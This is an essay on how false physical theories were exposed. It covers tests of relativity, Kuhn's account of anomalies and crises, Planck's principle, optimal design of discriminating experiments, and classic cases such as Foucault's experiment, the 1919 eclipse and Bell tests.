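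In 1938 Herbert Ives and G. R. Stilwell tested whether atoms vibrate more slowly when they move. They measured the light that fast hydrogen atoms emitted forward and backward. Motion shortens the wavelength ahead of the atoms and lengthens it behind them. If that were the only effect, the average of the two would equal the wavelength from an atom at rest. If the atoms also vibrate more slowly, the average rises by a fraction v²/2c², where v is the atoms' speed and c is the speed of light. This was about one part in 100,000 at the speeds they used. They found this increase, and Ives, who rejected relativity, took it as evidence for the ether theory of Lorentz and Joseph Larmor, which predicted the same slowing.

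Around 1940 physicists found a much larger effect in muons, short-lived particles that cosmic rays produce high in the atmosphere. A muon at rest lasts 2.2 microseconds on average. At 99.5% of the speed of light, muons need 5.4 microseconds to fall 1,600 m, so only about 9% would survive the fall if motion did not affect their decay. At that speed relativity slows their decay by a factor of 10, which raises the figure to 78%. In 1941 Bruno Rossi and David Hall compared muons at two altitudes in Colorado and found that slower ones decayed about three times as fast as faster ones, as relativity predicts.

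Most physicists had accepted relativity decades earlier. These experiments would have refuted any theory in which moving clocks do not slow down, but they could not have persuaded a physicist who held Lorentz's completed theory to give up the ether.

### One origin or many coincidences

Janssen (2002), in *Reconsidering a Scientific Revolution*, argues that there is good reason to prefer special relativity to Lorentz's ether theory even though they make the same predictions. In Lorentz's theory, the laws for electromagnetic fields and the laws for matter are both Lorentz invariant, but the theory doesn't explain why. Sandstone, wood and crystals must all contract by the same factor. The laws for electrons and muons must be Lorentz invariant too, although muons decay through a force that nobody knew about in 1904. Special relativity traces all of this to the structure of space and time that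 Hermann Minkowski described in 1908, because any law in such a space-time has to be Lorentz invariant.

Janssen modelled this argument on Salmon's reasoning about common causes. In his dissertation he calls it a knock-out argument against Lorentz's theory, though he defends Lorentz on other points. Lorentz kept the ether mainly because he thought a field had to be a state of something. Janssen thinks this reasoning is better than historians have usually allowed, because some philosophers still use a version of it to argue that space-time is a real thing that carries the fields.

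The philosopher Elie Zahar had given a different reason in 1973. He thought that Einstein's approach was better at suggesting new physics, and that it succeeded in this when general relativity explained Mercury's orbit. Janssen replies that Lorentz used the same symmetry productively. Lorentz's 1895 derivation of Fresnel's coefficient was mathematically equivalent to Laue's of 1907, and in 1899 he had already found the generalisation of Newton's second law that Planck published in 1906. If Mercury's orbit had been the deciding reason, Lorentz ought to have changed his mind in 1915, but he believed in the ether and absolute simultaneity until he died in 1928.

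Janssen's argument depends on whether space-time can explain anything. The philosopher Harvey Brown argued in *Physical Relativity* (2005) that it cannot. In his view, rods contract because of the forces that hold them together, and Minkowski's geometry only summarises the fact that the laws for all these forces are Lorentz invariant. If so, relativity explains why they all share this property no better than Lorentz's theory did.

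Brown's objection weakens the claim that relativity removes the coincidence, but it doesn't restore the ether. A physicist who accepts Brown's view has the same unexplained symmetry as Lorentz but one fewer assumption, since Lorentz also needed a state of absolute rest, which the symmetry makes undetectable. A defender of Lorentz could make the invariance of all laws a basic principle of the ether theory, which would then have predicted the behaviour of muons as firmly as relativity did. But that prediction would come entirely from the added principle, and nothing about an ether gives a reason to expect the principle to hold.

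## Did these theories fall because anomalies piled up?

Defenders of the ether had been repairing the theory for almost a century by the time most physicists gave it up. Thomas Kuhn used the ether as one of his three main examples of how an accepted theory breaks down in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the best-known attempt to explain how much a build-up of anomalies contributes to the breakdown.

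### From puzzle to crisis

Kuhn called the everyday research of people who share a paradigm "normal science". A paradigm, in his sense, is an accepted theory together with the standard problems, methods and instruments that students learn with it. Normal scientists use the theory to set themselves puzzles, such as calculating an orbit more exactly, and assume that a clever enough person can solve them. If somebody fails, colleagues blame the person, so Kuhn concluded in an essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970) that normal research tests the individual scientist rather than the current theory.

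Some puzzles resist even the best scientists and become anomalies, but most anomalies do a theory no harm. For sixty years after Newton's first calculation, his theory gave only half the observed motion of the Moon's perigee, the point of its orbit nearest the Earth. A few people proposed changing the law of gravity, but in 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the mathematics had been wrong, not the law. Newton's figure for the speed of sound was also about 15% too low, and experiments on heat, done for another purpose, eventually explained why. Kuhn (1962, ch. "The Response to Crisis") uses both cases to show that scientists are often right to wait before abandoning a theory.

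An anomaly leads to a crisis when leading scientists come to see it as the main problem of their field. They propose many different partial solutions, until they no longer agree on what the theory is. A crisis can end when someone solves the problem by ordinary methods, when everyone sets it aside for a later generation, or when a new theory replaces the old one.

Kuhn admitted that he had no general rule for which anomalies become serious. An anomaly might become serious because it contradicts a basic principle, lasts too long, or blocks something people need, as errors in Ptolemy's astronomy hindered calendar reform. Progress elsewhere could also make an old anomaly matter. Kuhn (1962), in *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, gives the example of metals that gain weight when roasted, although the phlogiston theory said that burning bodies lose something. A few Islamic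 chemists had known of this weight gain long before. Most later chemists were not troubled by it, because wood loses weight when it burns and not everyone took weight as a measure of the quantity of matter.

In the eighteenth century chemists began to weigh more carefully and to collect the gases that reactions gave off, and they found many more cases of substances gaining weight when roasted. Newton's theory also led them to conclude that a gain in weight must be a gain in matter. Some tried to explain the gain by suggesting that phlogiston had negative weight. Kuhn judged that by the early 1770s there were almost as many versions of the phlogiston theory as chemists working on gases. By then Antoine Lavoisier was starting the experiments that led him to replace it with his oxygen theory.

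Kuhn held that every theory faces anomalies at all times, so their existence alone is no reason to reject one. He also held that "the decision to reject one paradigm is always simultaneously the decision to accept another." He argued that research requires a paradigm, so a person who rejects one without adopting another has stopped doing science. If he was right on both points, anomalies can contribute to a theory's rejection but never cause it alone.

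### Was physics in crisis in 1900?

Kuhn thought an old theory's breakdown usually becomes obvious no more than a decade or two before the new theory appears. In physics he dated it to the 1890s, when nobody could fit a dragged ether into Maxwell's equations. The most quoted evidence for the mood of the time is a lecture Kelvin gave at the Royal Institution in London on 27 April 1900.

*Nineteenth century clouds over the dynamical theory of heat and light* (Kelvin, 1901), an extended version of the lecture, describes two problems, or "clouds", for the theory that heat and light are forms of motion. One was how the Earth can move through an ether that behaves like an elastic solid. Kelvin suggested that ether and matter might occupy the same space, so that the Earth would not have to push the ether aside. This would explain aberration but not the result of the Michelson–Morley experiment,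 in which he could find no flaw. He called the contraction proposed by FitzGerald and Lorentz a brilliant way out, but still judged this cloud "very dense".

The other cloud was the equipartition theorem, which disagreed with measured specific heats. Kelvin doubted the theorem. His assistant William Anderson worked out the results of more than five thousand collisions by hand, shuffling numbered cards to get random starting conditions. Kelvin took the results as further support for his doubts and suggested that physicists might have to abandon the theorem. The anomaly was real, but Kelvin was wrong to blame the theorem, which does follow from classical mechanics. Physicists later gave up classical mechanics instead.

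Kelvin never mentioned black-body radiation in his lecture, although textbooks say it was one of two small clouds he saw in a clear sky. Passon (2021), in *Kelvin's clouds*, checked thirteen accounts of the lecture in textbooks and popular books and found all of them inaccurate. Twelve named black-body radiation as one of the clouds. Kelvin also did not call the clouds small or say that they would soon disappear. The remark that nothing new remains to be discovered in physics, which writers often add, appears nowhere in his work.

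The lecture is weak evidence for what physicists in general felt. Kelvin was 75, and Passon cites the historian Ole Knudsen's view that he had by then fallen hopelessly behind the newer trends. Many younger physicists were already trying to base all of physics on electromagnetism, so losing the mechanical picture would not have shocked them. Another historian, Richard Staley, argues that physicists created the label "classical physics" around 1911, together with "modern physics", and that it makes the nineteenth century look more uniform than it was.

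Planck's case fits Kuhn's sequence badly. Planck introduced his quanta in 1900 but came to think only around 1908 that classical physics had no room for them, so physicists recognised the conflict after the new idea had appeared. Kuhn quotes Einstein's recollection, published in 1949, that it was as if the ground had been pulled from under him. Kuhn's quotations from the physicist Wolfgang Pauli are better evidence because they come from letters written at the time. Pauli complained that physics was terribly confused and wished he were a film comedian, and less than five months later he wrote that Werner Heisenberg's new theory had given him hope. But those letters date from 1925, when physicists were struggling with the early quantum theory that Planck and Einstein had begun, not with classical physics.

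Relativity is a better fit for Kuhn's claim that a crisis comes before a new theory, because ether theories really had multiplied. But by 1904 Lorentz had explained most of the awkward results, including aberration and Fizeau's experiment, the two that Einstein recalled as having been enough for him. Kuhn's answer is that Einstein saw such results as evidence against the theory, while Lorentz saw them as puzzles he had solved. That seems a fair description of the two men, but it makes Kuhn's claim hard to test, because if a solved puzzle can count as a crisis for one physicist, a historian can find a crisis before almost any new theory.

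### Rejecting a theory without a replacement

Kline (1988), in *On The Intertheoretic Competition Hypothesis*, denies that scientists need a rival theory before they can reject the one they have. Kuhn had argued that if every misfit with the data refuted a theory, scientists would have to reject all theories all the time. If only severe misfits count, scientists must be able to tell which are severe, and Kline thinks Kuhn relied on Duhem's argument to show that they can't, because an auxiliary assumption may always be at fault.

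Kline replies that Duhem's argument shows only that a refutation is never certain. If scientists have shown that the auxiliary assumptions are extremely probable, they can reasonably conclude that the theory is false, and they can change their minds later. Rejecting a theory also differs from no longer using it. Physicists know that classical mechanics is false but use it more often than the theories that replaced it. Kuhn's claim is more plausible as a claim about use, since a researcher with no theory has little to calculate with.

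One of Kline's examples concerns the dark lines in the Sun's spectrum. In the 1830s the British scientists John Herschel and David Brewster thought that gases in the Sun's atmosphere absorbed the missing colours. The Edinburgh physicist James Forbes reasoned that light from the edge of the Sun's disc travels further through that atmosphere, so its dark lines should be broader and more numerous. During an eclipse in 1836 he saw no difference and concluded that the idea was wrong. Brewster repeated the work and agreed, although neither had another explanation.

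Kline accepts that Kuhn might call this a mere hypothesis rather than a theory, so he adds two larger cases. By the accepted laws of refraction, sunlight passing through Newton's prism should have formed a circular image. It formed an oblong one, and Newton showed that better measurements could not remove the difference. This is a doubtful example, because Newton published the result together with his own theory of colours. In the other case, Maxwell was troubled by the specific heats of gases. He tried more and more complicated molecular structures, then tried to prove that none would work. He decided that the kinetic theory was beyond repair, though he had no idea what should replace it.

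Kline is right that scientists can judge a theory false before they have a better one, as Kepler did with his model of Mars. But several of these judgements turned out badly. In 1859 Kirchhoff explained the dark lines in the Sun's spectrum by absorption in its atmosphere, an explanation that had earlier been rejected. The kinetic theory also survived being judged false, because the error was in the classical mechanics that Maxwell had applied to molecules. Stas had no rival theory when he rejected Prout's whole-number atomic weights, which were closer to the truth than he thought. Feyerabend, whom Kline discusses in a note, argued that having a rival helps. A good successor also shows exactly where the old theory goes wrong. Scientists who have only the anomaly know that something is false, but may well reject the wrong part.

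### Do the opponents have to die?

Even when a rival theory is available, some scientists reject it, as Lorentz did when he refused to give up the ether. Planck wrote that a new truth triumphs "because its opponents eventually die" and a new generation grows up with it, not because it convinces those opponents. If that were generally true, the fall of a false theory would depend more on how long its supporters live than on the evidence against it.

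Planck and Kuhn both relied on examples they had chosen. In *Scrutinizing Science* (1988), Arthur Donovan, Larry Laudan and Rachel Laudan tried to be more systematic by turning claims by Kuhn, Lakatos and others into short theses and having historians compare them with particular episodes. Case studies can refute a claim about what always happens, but a few cannot show how often something happens. Planck's remark is easier to test with numbers, because researchers can look up scientists' ages and when they changed their minds.

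In 1978 David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested Planck's remark on Darwin's theory by following what 78 scientists wrote from the publication of *On the Origin of Species* in 1859 until 1869. Hektoen International reports that age had no influence on who accepted evolution, while other accounts of the study describe a weak effect. Geologists did the opposite of what Planck described when they accepted plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's outer shell consists of moving plates. According to *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?*, older geologists adopted it more readily than younger ones, arguably because their jobs were more secure. H. Gilman McCann found that the first French chemists to accept the oxygen theory were middle-aged men close to Lavoisier. Younger chemists led the way only after 1785, when most of the profession was changing sides.

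In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied what happens to a research field when a leading scientist dies. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active between 1975 and 2003, and used keywords, titles and abstracts to find the small fields each had worked in. They compared these 3,076 fields with 31,142 similar fields whose leading scientists had not died. The table gives the estimated change after a death, relative to the comparison fields. The grants are from the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research.

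| Who did the work | Papers | Grants |
|---|---|---|
| The dead scientist's former co-authors | −20.7% | −23.3% |
| Everyone else | +8.6% | +11.6% |
| All authors together | +5.2% | +4.7% |

The two totals are too uncertain to distinguish from no change, but the opposite changes for co-authors and outsiders are clear. The outsiders mostly came from other fields, drew on newer ideas and wrote papers that were unusually likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the eminent scientists had kept them out by controlling grants or journals. Outsiders seem to have been unwilling to challenge a famous scientist in the scientist's own field. The effect was also weaker where the former co-authors held influential positions.

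This supports Planck on who enters a field, but not on how false theories fall. The study counts papers and grants, and an outsider's paper need not contradict anything the dead scientist believed. The newcomers wrote less on their previous subjects, so their total output did not rise. Azoulay and colleagues describe their subject as normal science, and note that studies of major theory changes have found little support for Planck's remark.

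### Could a count of anomalies have given a warning?

If anomalies prepare the fall of a theory, a growing list of them could serve as a warning, but the list would be incomplete because people often fail to notice anomalies. *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries* describes an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman briefly showed people playing cards, some of them in the wrong colour, such as a black four of hearts. At first people confidently identified these as ordinary cards. Even when they saw the cards for forty times as long as they needed to recognise a normal one, they misidentified more than a tenth of the wrongly coloured cards.

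Chemists made a similar mistake with oxygen. They tested the quality of air by mixing two volumes of it with one volume of nitric oxide over water. By Kuhn's account, ordinary air left about one volume of gas, and anything else was supposed to leave more. Oxygen also left about one volume, so both Joseph Priestley and Lavoisier at first took it for air. Much later, and partly by accident, Priestley added four times as much nitric oxide and found that almost no gas remained. Chemists had missed the anomaly because they designed the standard test without expecting such a gas.

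A longer list of anomalies may also reflect better research rather than a worse theory. Kuhn pointed out that the more precise a paradigm is, the more easily its users notice that something is wrong. Astronomers found anomalies in Newton's theory because they could calculate orbits so well, and they explained nearly all of these anomalies within the theory. According to Kuhn, even the anomaly in Mercury's orbit played no part in creating the crisis that led to relativity. Wien's law, by contrast, had hardly any known anomalies until 1899 and was rejected by the end of 1900.

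Kuhn's own warning sign was a growing number of repairs that contradict one another. He thought astronomers before Copernicus had reached this point by adding circle after circle to Ptolemy's system. In the 1970s the historian Owen Gingerich recalculated planetary tables from the period and found that they used Ptolemy's scheme almost unchanged, so people may see even this sign only in hindsight.

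Lakatos agreed with Kuhn that scientists keep theories despite anomalies and abandon them only for better ones. But he objected that Kuhn gave no standard for judging whether a crisis was justified, which reduced scientific revolutions to crowd psychology. He proposed asking whether the repairs to a theory predict new facts that turn out to be true. Astronomers explained the anomalies in Uranus's orbit by proposing another planet, which led to the discovery of Neptune. They tried the same repair for Mercury, but nobody ever reliably saw the proposed planet, Vulcan.

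This test is more informative than counting anomalies, but it works slowly. Nobody could have known at first that the search for Vulcan would fail, and Lakatos accepted that a theory doing badly might recover. He cited Prout's hypothesis as an example of a theory that made progress despite its anomalies. Better measurements only confirmed those anomalies until Aston separated the isotopes.

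## How is an experiment designed so that rival theories disagree?

Astronomers found the anomaly in Mercury's orbit by accident, while trying to improve their tables. Scientists who have two rival theories can instead calculate in advance where the predictions differ. The best place to measure is where that difference is largest compared with the measurement error.

### Better instruments or a better place to measure

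Suppose Theory A says that y = x, Theory B says that y = x − 0.001x², and each measurement of y has a random error of 0.01. The gap between the predictions is 0.001x². Averaging n independent measurements divides the random error by √n, so the gap in standard deviations is

0.001x² × √n/0.01 = 0.1x²√n.

To separate the theories by three standard deviations, n must be at least 900/x⁴.

| x | Theory A | Theory B | Gap in standard deviations, one measurement | Measurements needed for three |
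|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.1 | 900 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.996 | 0.4 | 57 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.991 | 0.9 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.975 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.9 | 10 | 1 |

Doubling x helps as much as taking sixteen times as many measurements. In practice it may help more, because averaging reduces only random errors. If an instrument always reads 0.001 too low, 900 measurements at x = 1 would average about 0.999 even if Theory A were true. At x = 10, the same error is only a hundredth of the gap between the theories' predictions.

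Moving to a new regime can also make the measurements worse. If the error is 1% of the reading instead of a fixed 0.01, one measurement at x = 10 separates the theories by only one standard deviation, and nine measurements are needed to separate them by three. Kaufmann had this difficulty with his fast electrons, because the theories differed most at speeds where nobody had tested the apparatus.

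### Rivals with adjustable constants

Theories usually contain constants that scientists fit to the data. If Theory A says only that y = ax, with a unknown, the measurement at x = 10 is useless by itself, because a = 0.99 gives 9.9 as well. In 1975 the statisticians Anthony Atkinson and Valerii Fedorov proposed a way of choosing measurements that allows for this, now known as T-optimality. As *Robust T-optimal discriminating designs* (2013) explains, the experimenter fixes one theory and its constants, lets the rival come as close to it as it can, and picks the measurements that make the remaining disagreement largest. Here the quantity to maximise is

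T = minimum over a of Σ wᵢ [B(xᵢ) − axᵢ]²,

where B(xᵢ) is Theory B's prediction at the point xᵢ and wᵢ is the share of the measurements made there.

If x can be anything from 0 to 10, the best plan makes about 71% of the measurements at x = 4.14 and 29% at x = 10. With only four measurements, taking three at 4.14 and one at 10 separates the theories by 3.4 standard deviations, even after a is adjusted to give Theory A its best fit. Four evenly spaced measurements, at 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10, separate them by 2.8 standard deviations, and four at x = 10 don't separate them at all.

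Spacing observations evenly is common but inefficient for telling rival theories apart. *T-optimal designs for discrimination between two polynomial models* (2012) compares two ways of placing 48 observations between −1 and 1. The usual design puts 12 at each of four equally spaced points, while a T-optimal design puts 8 at each end and 16 at each of −1/2 and 1/2. The usual design would need about 58% more observations to distinguish a straight line from a curve with an added cubic term as well as the T-optimal design does.

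### Expected information

In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley suggested choosing the experiment from which people should expect to learn most. *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* describes his idea as maximising the expected information in the final probabilities. A common modern form, which *Efficient Bayesian experimentation using an expected information gain lower bound* (2015) also uses, compares the probabilities before and after the experiment:

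expected gain = Σ p(y) × Σ p(θ|y) log₂[p(θ|y)/p(θ)].

The first sum runs over the possible results y and the second over the possible answers θ, which here are "Theory A" and "Theory B". An answer has probability p(θ) before the experiment and p(θ|y) after the result y. The second sum measures how much one result would change these probabilities, and the first averages that change over all possible results.

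If A and B start out equally probable, no experiment can yield more than one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. A single measurement at x = 1 yields about 0.002 bits on average, and one at x = 10 yields almost the full bit. Increasing x to 100 would make T ten thousand times larger but add almost no information.

The expected gain also depends on what people already believe. For someone who is 99% sure of Theory A, even a perfect experiment has an expected gain of only 0.08 bits. This is a weakness when the aim is to expose a false theory that predicts well. Hardly anyone doubts such a theory, so the calculation will rank other experiments above a test of it.

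### When the true theory is not on the list

Both methods use only the candidate theories' predictions, so they work properly only if one of the candidates is true or nearly true. Suppose the truth is a third law, y = x − 0.0001x³. At x = 10 it gives 9.9, the same as Theory B. The best experiment for choosing between A and B would favour B by ten standard deviations, although B is false. Measurements at x = 20 would reveal the error, because the true value there is 19.2 and B predicts 19.6.

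*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) warns that when the assumed model is wrong, expected information gain can favour experiments that only look informative. It proposes planning for the worst case when the real probabilities can differ from the assumed ones by up to a set amount. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) reports that its method can match the standard one when the model is right and tends to do better when the model is wrong. Catanach and Das (2023), in *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification*, instead score an experiment by how well it would reveal that the model is wrong. They tried this on models of a vibrating spring and an F-16 aircraft.

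These methods can protect against a faulty list of candidate theories, but they do not supply the missing theory. A simple precaution is to take some measurements where the candidates agree. If the results differ from their shared prediction, none of them is right.

### The bright spot

In 1818 Fresnel entered his wave theory of light for a prize offered by the French Academy of Sciences. One of the judges, Siméon Denis Poisson, preferred the emission theory, in which light consists of tiny projectiles. He worked out that, if Fresnel was right, the centre of the shadow of a small round disc should be about as bright as if the disc were not there, which he thought was absurd. Arago, another of the judges, tested this with a metal disc 2 mm wide and saw the bright spot. Fresnel won the prize in 1819.

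Every point on the disc's edge is equally far from the centre of the shadow, so the waves that pass the edge arrive there in step and reinforce one another, producing a bright spot. Particles travelling in straight lines would leave the centre dark. The predictions differed so much that Arago needed no precise measurement, but he had to look in the right place, because a metre behind such a disc the spot is only about 0.4 mm across. Two observers had seen it about a century earlier, but nobody had recognised its importance.

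### Light in water

The bright spot did not end the argument, and in 1838 Arago proposed an experiment that would, he said, decide "mathematically" between the two theories. Both explained refraction, the bending of light as it enters water, but they predicted different speeds for light in water. In the emission theory, water attracts the projectiles as they reach its surface. This increases their speed into the water but not along the surface, so their path bends downwards and they travel about 4/3 as fast as in air. In the wave theory, light bends the same way because the waves slow down, to about 3/4 of their speed in air.

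Arago wanted to send two flashes to a rapidly turning mirror, one through air and one through water. The mirror would turn slightly between their arrivals and reflect them in different directions. Léon Foucault described the plan in his 1853 thesis, *Sur les vitesses relatives de la lumière dans l'air et dans l'eau*. With 14 m of water and a mirror turning 1,000 times a second, the shift would be only half an arcminute. But the wave and particle theories of light predicted shifts in opposite directions, so the experimenter did not have to measure either speed accurately.

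Nobody could know which way the turning mirror would be facing when a flash arrived, so Arago would have needed many observers with telescopes all round it, and repeated flashes until one happened to reach somebody. Foucault solved this in 1850 by having a fixed mirror send the light back to the turning one, so that the image always appeared in nearly the same place. He saw that the greenish image, made by light that had passed through water, had shifted further than the colourless one, which showed that light travels more slowly in water.

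Foucault concluded that the "system of emission" was incompatible with the facts. Duhem stressed the word "system" because the prediction that light speeds up in water came from combining the idea that light consists of projectiles with assumptions about the forces that water exerts on them. He thought physicists could have built an emission theory that agreed with Foucault's result if they had wanted to.

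*De l'impossibilité de l'expérience cruciale en physique* (Morizot, 2023) supports Duhem with historical evidence. Between 1637 and 1801, scholars explained light in four main ways, and each explanation had at least two supporters who drew opposite conclusions about light's speed in water. Their conclusions usually depended on how they thought light interacts with matter. René Descartes wrote in his notes that light passes more easily through denser bodies, apparently before he knew the law of refraction that he later used to support this.

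Duhem also objected that even if an experiment did refute one hypothesis, it would not prove the other, because nobody can be sure of having listed every possibility. Arago had treated light as either a body or a wave in the ether, but Maxwell later described it as an electromagnetic disturbance. In 1905 Einstein proposed that light carries its energy in separate portions, and physicists now accept both this and Foucault's result.

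*Crucial Experiments Vindicated* (2015) replies that scientists can state the result of such an experiment without using either theory, and that the result remains stable when theories change. This is true of Foucault's result, which physicists still accept even though they have abandoned the ether. Duhem is right that the experiment could not prove what light is, but it did refute the only emission theory that anyone had worked out in detail. Nobody found new forces that would bend projectiles of light correctly while also slowing them down.

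### The eclipse of 1919

General relativity predicts that the Sun's gravity shifts the apparent position of a star seen at the Sun's edge by 1.75 arcseconds. If gravity acted on light but space were not curved, the shift would be half as large, 0.87 arcseconds, which the English astronomer Arthur Eddington called the Newtonian value. A third possibility was no shift at all. The shift is inversely proportional to the distance from the Sun's centre, so astronomers needed bright stars close to the Sun, which they could photograph only during a total eclipse. Frank Dyson, the Astronomer Royal, saw that the eclipse of 29 May 1919 offered an unusually good opportunity because the Sun would be in front of the Hyades, a cluster of bright stars.

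Dyson organised two expeditions. Charles Davidson and Andrew Crommelin took two telescopes to Sobral in Brazil, and Eddington and Edwin Cottingham took one to the island of Principe, off West Africa. The astronomers compared eclipse photographs with photographs of the same stars at night, looking for shifts of around a hundredth of a millimetre. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody (2020), in *The 1919 eclipse results that verified General Relativity and their later detractors*, reanalysed the published data and give these figures:

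| Telescope | Deflection at the Sun's edge (arcseconds) | Standard deviations from 1.75 | Standard deviations from 0.87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sobral, 4-inch lens | 1.98 ± 0.18 | 1.3 | 6.2 |
| Principe | 1.61 ± 0.45 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| Sobral, wide-field | 0.93 or 1.52, no error stated | – | – |

Dyson and his team at the Greenwich observatory discarded the results in the last row. The Sun had heated the mirror that fed the wide-field telescope, and the telescope's eclipse photographs were out of focus. A change in magnification between the eclipse and night photographs can also move the stars' images outwards, as gravity does. Magnification moves the outermost images most and gravity moves the innermost ones most, so astronomers can separate the two effects if they have enough stars. When the team calculated the change in magnification from the same blurred images, they got a deflection of 0.93.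 When they assumed the magnification had not changed, they got 1.52.

Like the adjustable constant in Theory A, the magnification lets each theory come closer to the data. Eddington calculated that, for his stars, the two theories' predictions differed by 0.6 arcseconds if the magnification was known but by only about 0.3 if it was unknown. He therefore determined the magnification separately, from photographs of another part of the sky.

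In 1980 the philosophers John Earman and Clark Glymour argued that the discarded photographs were as good as those from Principe, and accused Eddington of bias. Eddington was indeed already convinced of general relativity. But *Not Only Because of Theory* (2007), by the physicist Daniel Kennefick, shows from letters and worksheets that Dyson's team at Greenwich analysed the Sobral photographs without Eddington, and that Dyson almost certainly made the decision. Dyson had been sceptical of the theory, and wrote that the result was "contrary to my expectations". In his first draft he averaged the results from the two Sobral telescopes and got 1.83, close to Einstein's value. Eddington objected that it was arbitrary to improve the agreement by including a result that disagreed.

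Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody argue that Earman and Glymour also made a statistical mistake by treating the scatter among the wide-field photographs, 0.48 arcseconds, as the whole uncertainty of the result, which leaves out a distortion common to all the photographs. Even with that figure, combining the results from all three telescopes gives 1.82 ± 0.16 arcseconds, which is 5.9 standard deviations from the half-deflection. Such combinations are only a rough guide because they treat the errors as random and independent, but they suggest that dropping the wide-field photographs did not decide the outcome. For the 1979 Einstein centenary, astronomers of the Royal Greenwich Observatory remeasured the surviving Sobral photographs with modern equipment and got 1.90 ± 0.11 arcseconds from the 4-inch lens and 1.55 ± 0.34 from the wide-field telescope.

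The expeditions could distinguish a deflection of 0.87 arcseconds from one of 1.75, but they could not show that 1.75 was exactly right. Erwin Freundlich attempted a more precise measurement at an eclipse in 1929, when the stars were much less favourably placed. According to *Shadow in the Galactic Center* (2025), he found about 2.2 arcseconds and concluded that the deflection was probably greater than Einstein had predicted. Eddington replied that he found it hard to believe 1.75 could be wrong. He was right, but he was relying on the theory. Astronomers confirmed the value precisely only after they began using radio telescopes, which can observe distant sources near the Sun without an eclipse.

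### Bell tests

In 1964 the physicist John Bell found a way to test a class of theories all at once, including ones nobody had thought of yet. In these theories, called local realist, particles carry properties that determine the result of any measurement, and nothing done to one particle can affect another faster than light.

Two distant stations each receive one particle of a pair. Each station chooses at random between two settings of its instrument, and the result is always +1 or −1. Suppose the properties of one particle would give P at one setting and P′ at the other, and those of its partner would give Q and Q′. Then

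PQ + PQ′ + P′Q − P′Q′ = P(Q + Q′) + P′(Q − Q′).

Because Q and Q′ are each +1 or −1, one bracket is 0 and the other is 2 or −2, so the total is always 2 or −2. The experimenters can measure only one of the four products on any pair, so they average each product over many pairs and combine the averages in the same way. If a local realist theory is true, the combination, called S, cannot exceed 2.

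Quantum theory predicts larger values of S for some entangled pairs, whose particles it cannot fully describe separately. For suitably entangled electrons, the average product is the cosine of the angle between the two settings. With settings of 0° and 90° at one station and 45° and −45° at the other, three averages are 0.71 and the fourth is −0.71, so S is 2.83. If both stations used 0° and 90°, quantum theory would give S = 0, and the experiment could not distinguish it from local realism.

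Until 2015, every such experiment relied on extra assumptions. If the detectors missed many particles, the ones they caught might not have been typical, and if the stations were too close together, a signal could have passed between them during a measurement. *Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins* (2015) reports an experiment with electrons in two diamonds 1.3 km apart, which light takes about 4 microseconds to cross. A separate signal showed when a pair was ready, so the experimenters could count every trial. After 245 trials, S was 2.42 ± 0.20, about two standard deviations above the limit. A local realist theory had at most a 3.9% chance of producing a value that large, so the result is modest evidence by itself.

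*Loophole-free Bell test using electron spins in diamond* (2016) describes a second run of the original experiment. Within three months of the first result, according to the paper, two other groups reported violations of Bell's inequality using photons, and by the end of the year there were first signs of a violation with rubidium atoms. Experiments on such different systems are unlikely to share an error.

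Bell's argument rules out local realist theories without listing them, so it overcomes Duhem's objection that the list of rivals is never complete. Duhem's other objection, that an experiment tests a bundle of assumptions together, still applies. Deriving the limit of 2 also requires assuming that the choice of settings does not depend on the particles' properties, and a physicist may give up that assumption, or locality, or the idea that the properties determine the results.

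### When no experiment can separate them

David Bohm's 1952 theory gives up locality. Its particles always have definite positions and are guided by a wave that can respond instantly to distant events. If the particles' starting positions follow the probabilities that quantum mechanics assigns, the theory makes the same predictions as ordinary non-relativistic quantum mechanics for every experiment. Lorentz's completed ether theory and special relativity also make the same predictions as each other. In both cases the predictions never differ, so T and the expected information are zero for every design.

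Such an equivalence can depend on an assumption that might be false. The physicist Antony Valentini has suggested that in the very early universe the particles' positions did not yet follow the quantum probabilities. If so, Bohm's theory would predict small departures from quantum mechanics, which might be visible today in the faint radiation left over from that time. Nobody has found any such departures.

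## How do the routes compare in speed, cost and false alarms?

The table below sorts false theories by the main route that exposed them. The dates run from a theory's first success to the result or argument that showed it was wrong, and the early dates are approximate. The parallax row instead shows the wait for a single test.

| Main route | False theory | Dates | Years | What had to exist first | A false alarm by the same route |
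|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More precise measurement | Motionless Earth (tested by stellar parallax) | c. 270 BC–1838 | about 2,100 | A telescope that could measure a third of an arcsecond | Hooke's parallax, 1674 |
| More precise measurement | Planets on circles | c. 150–1609 | about 1,450 | Brahe's observations | The muon's magnetism, 2021–2025 |
| More precise measurement | Newton's gravity | 1687–1915 | 228 | A trusted calculation of the planets' pulls, and general relativity | The residual in Venus's orbit, 1895 |
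| New instrument | Ptolemy's placing of Venus | c. 150–1610 | about 1,450 | The telescope | N-rays, 1903–1904 |
| Extrapolation | Wien's law | 1896–1900 | 4 | A way to isolate waves of 51 µm | None known |
| Extrapolation | Newton's constant mass | 1687–1901 | 214 | Fast electrons from radium | Kaufmann's evidence against relativity, 1905 |
| Unification | Kelvin's age of the Earth | 1862–c. 1907 | about 45 | Radioactive decay as a clock | Dumas's doubts about atoms, 1836 |
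| Several together | The ether | 1818–1905 | 87 | A rival theory, special relativity | Miller's ether wind, 1920s |

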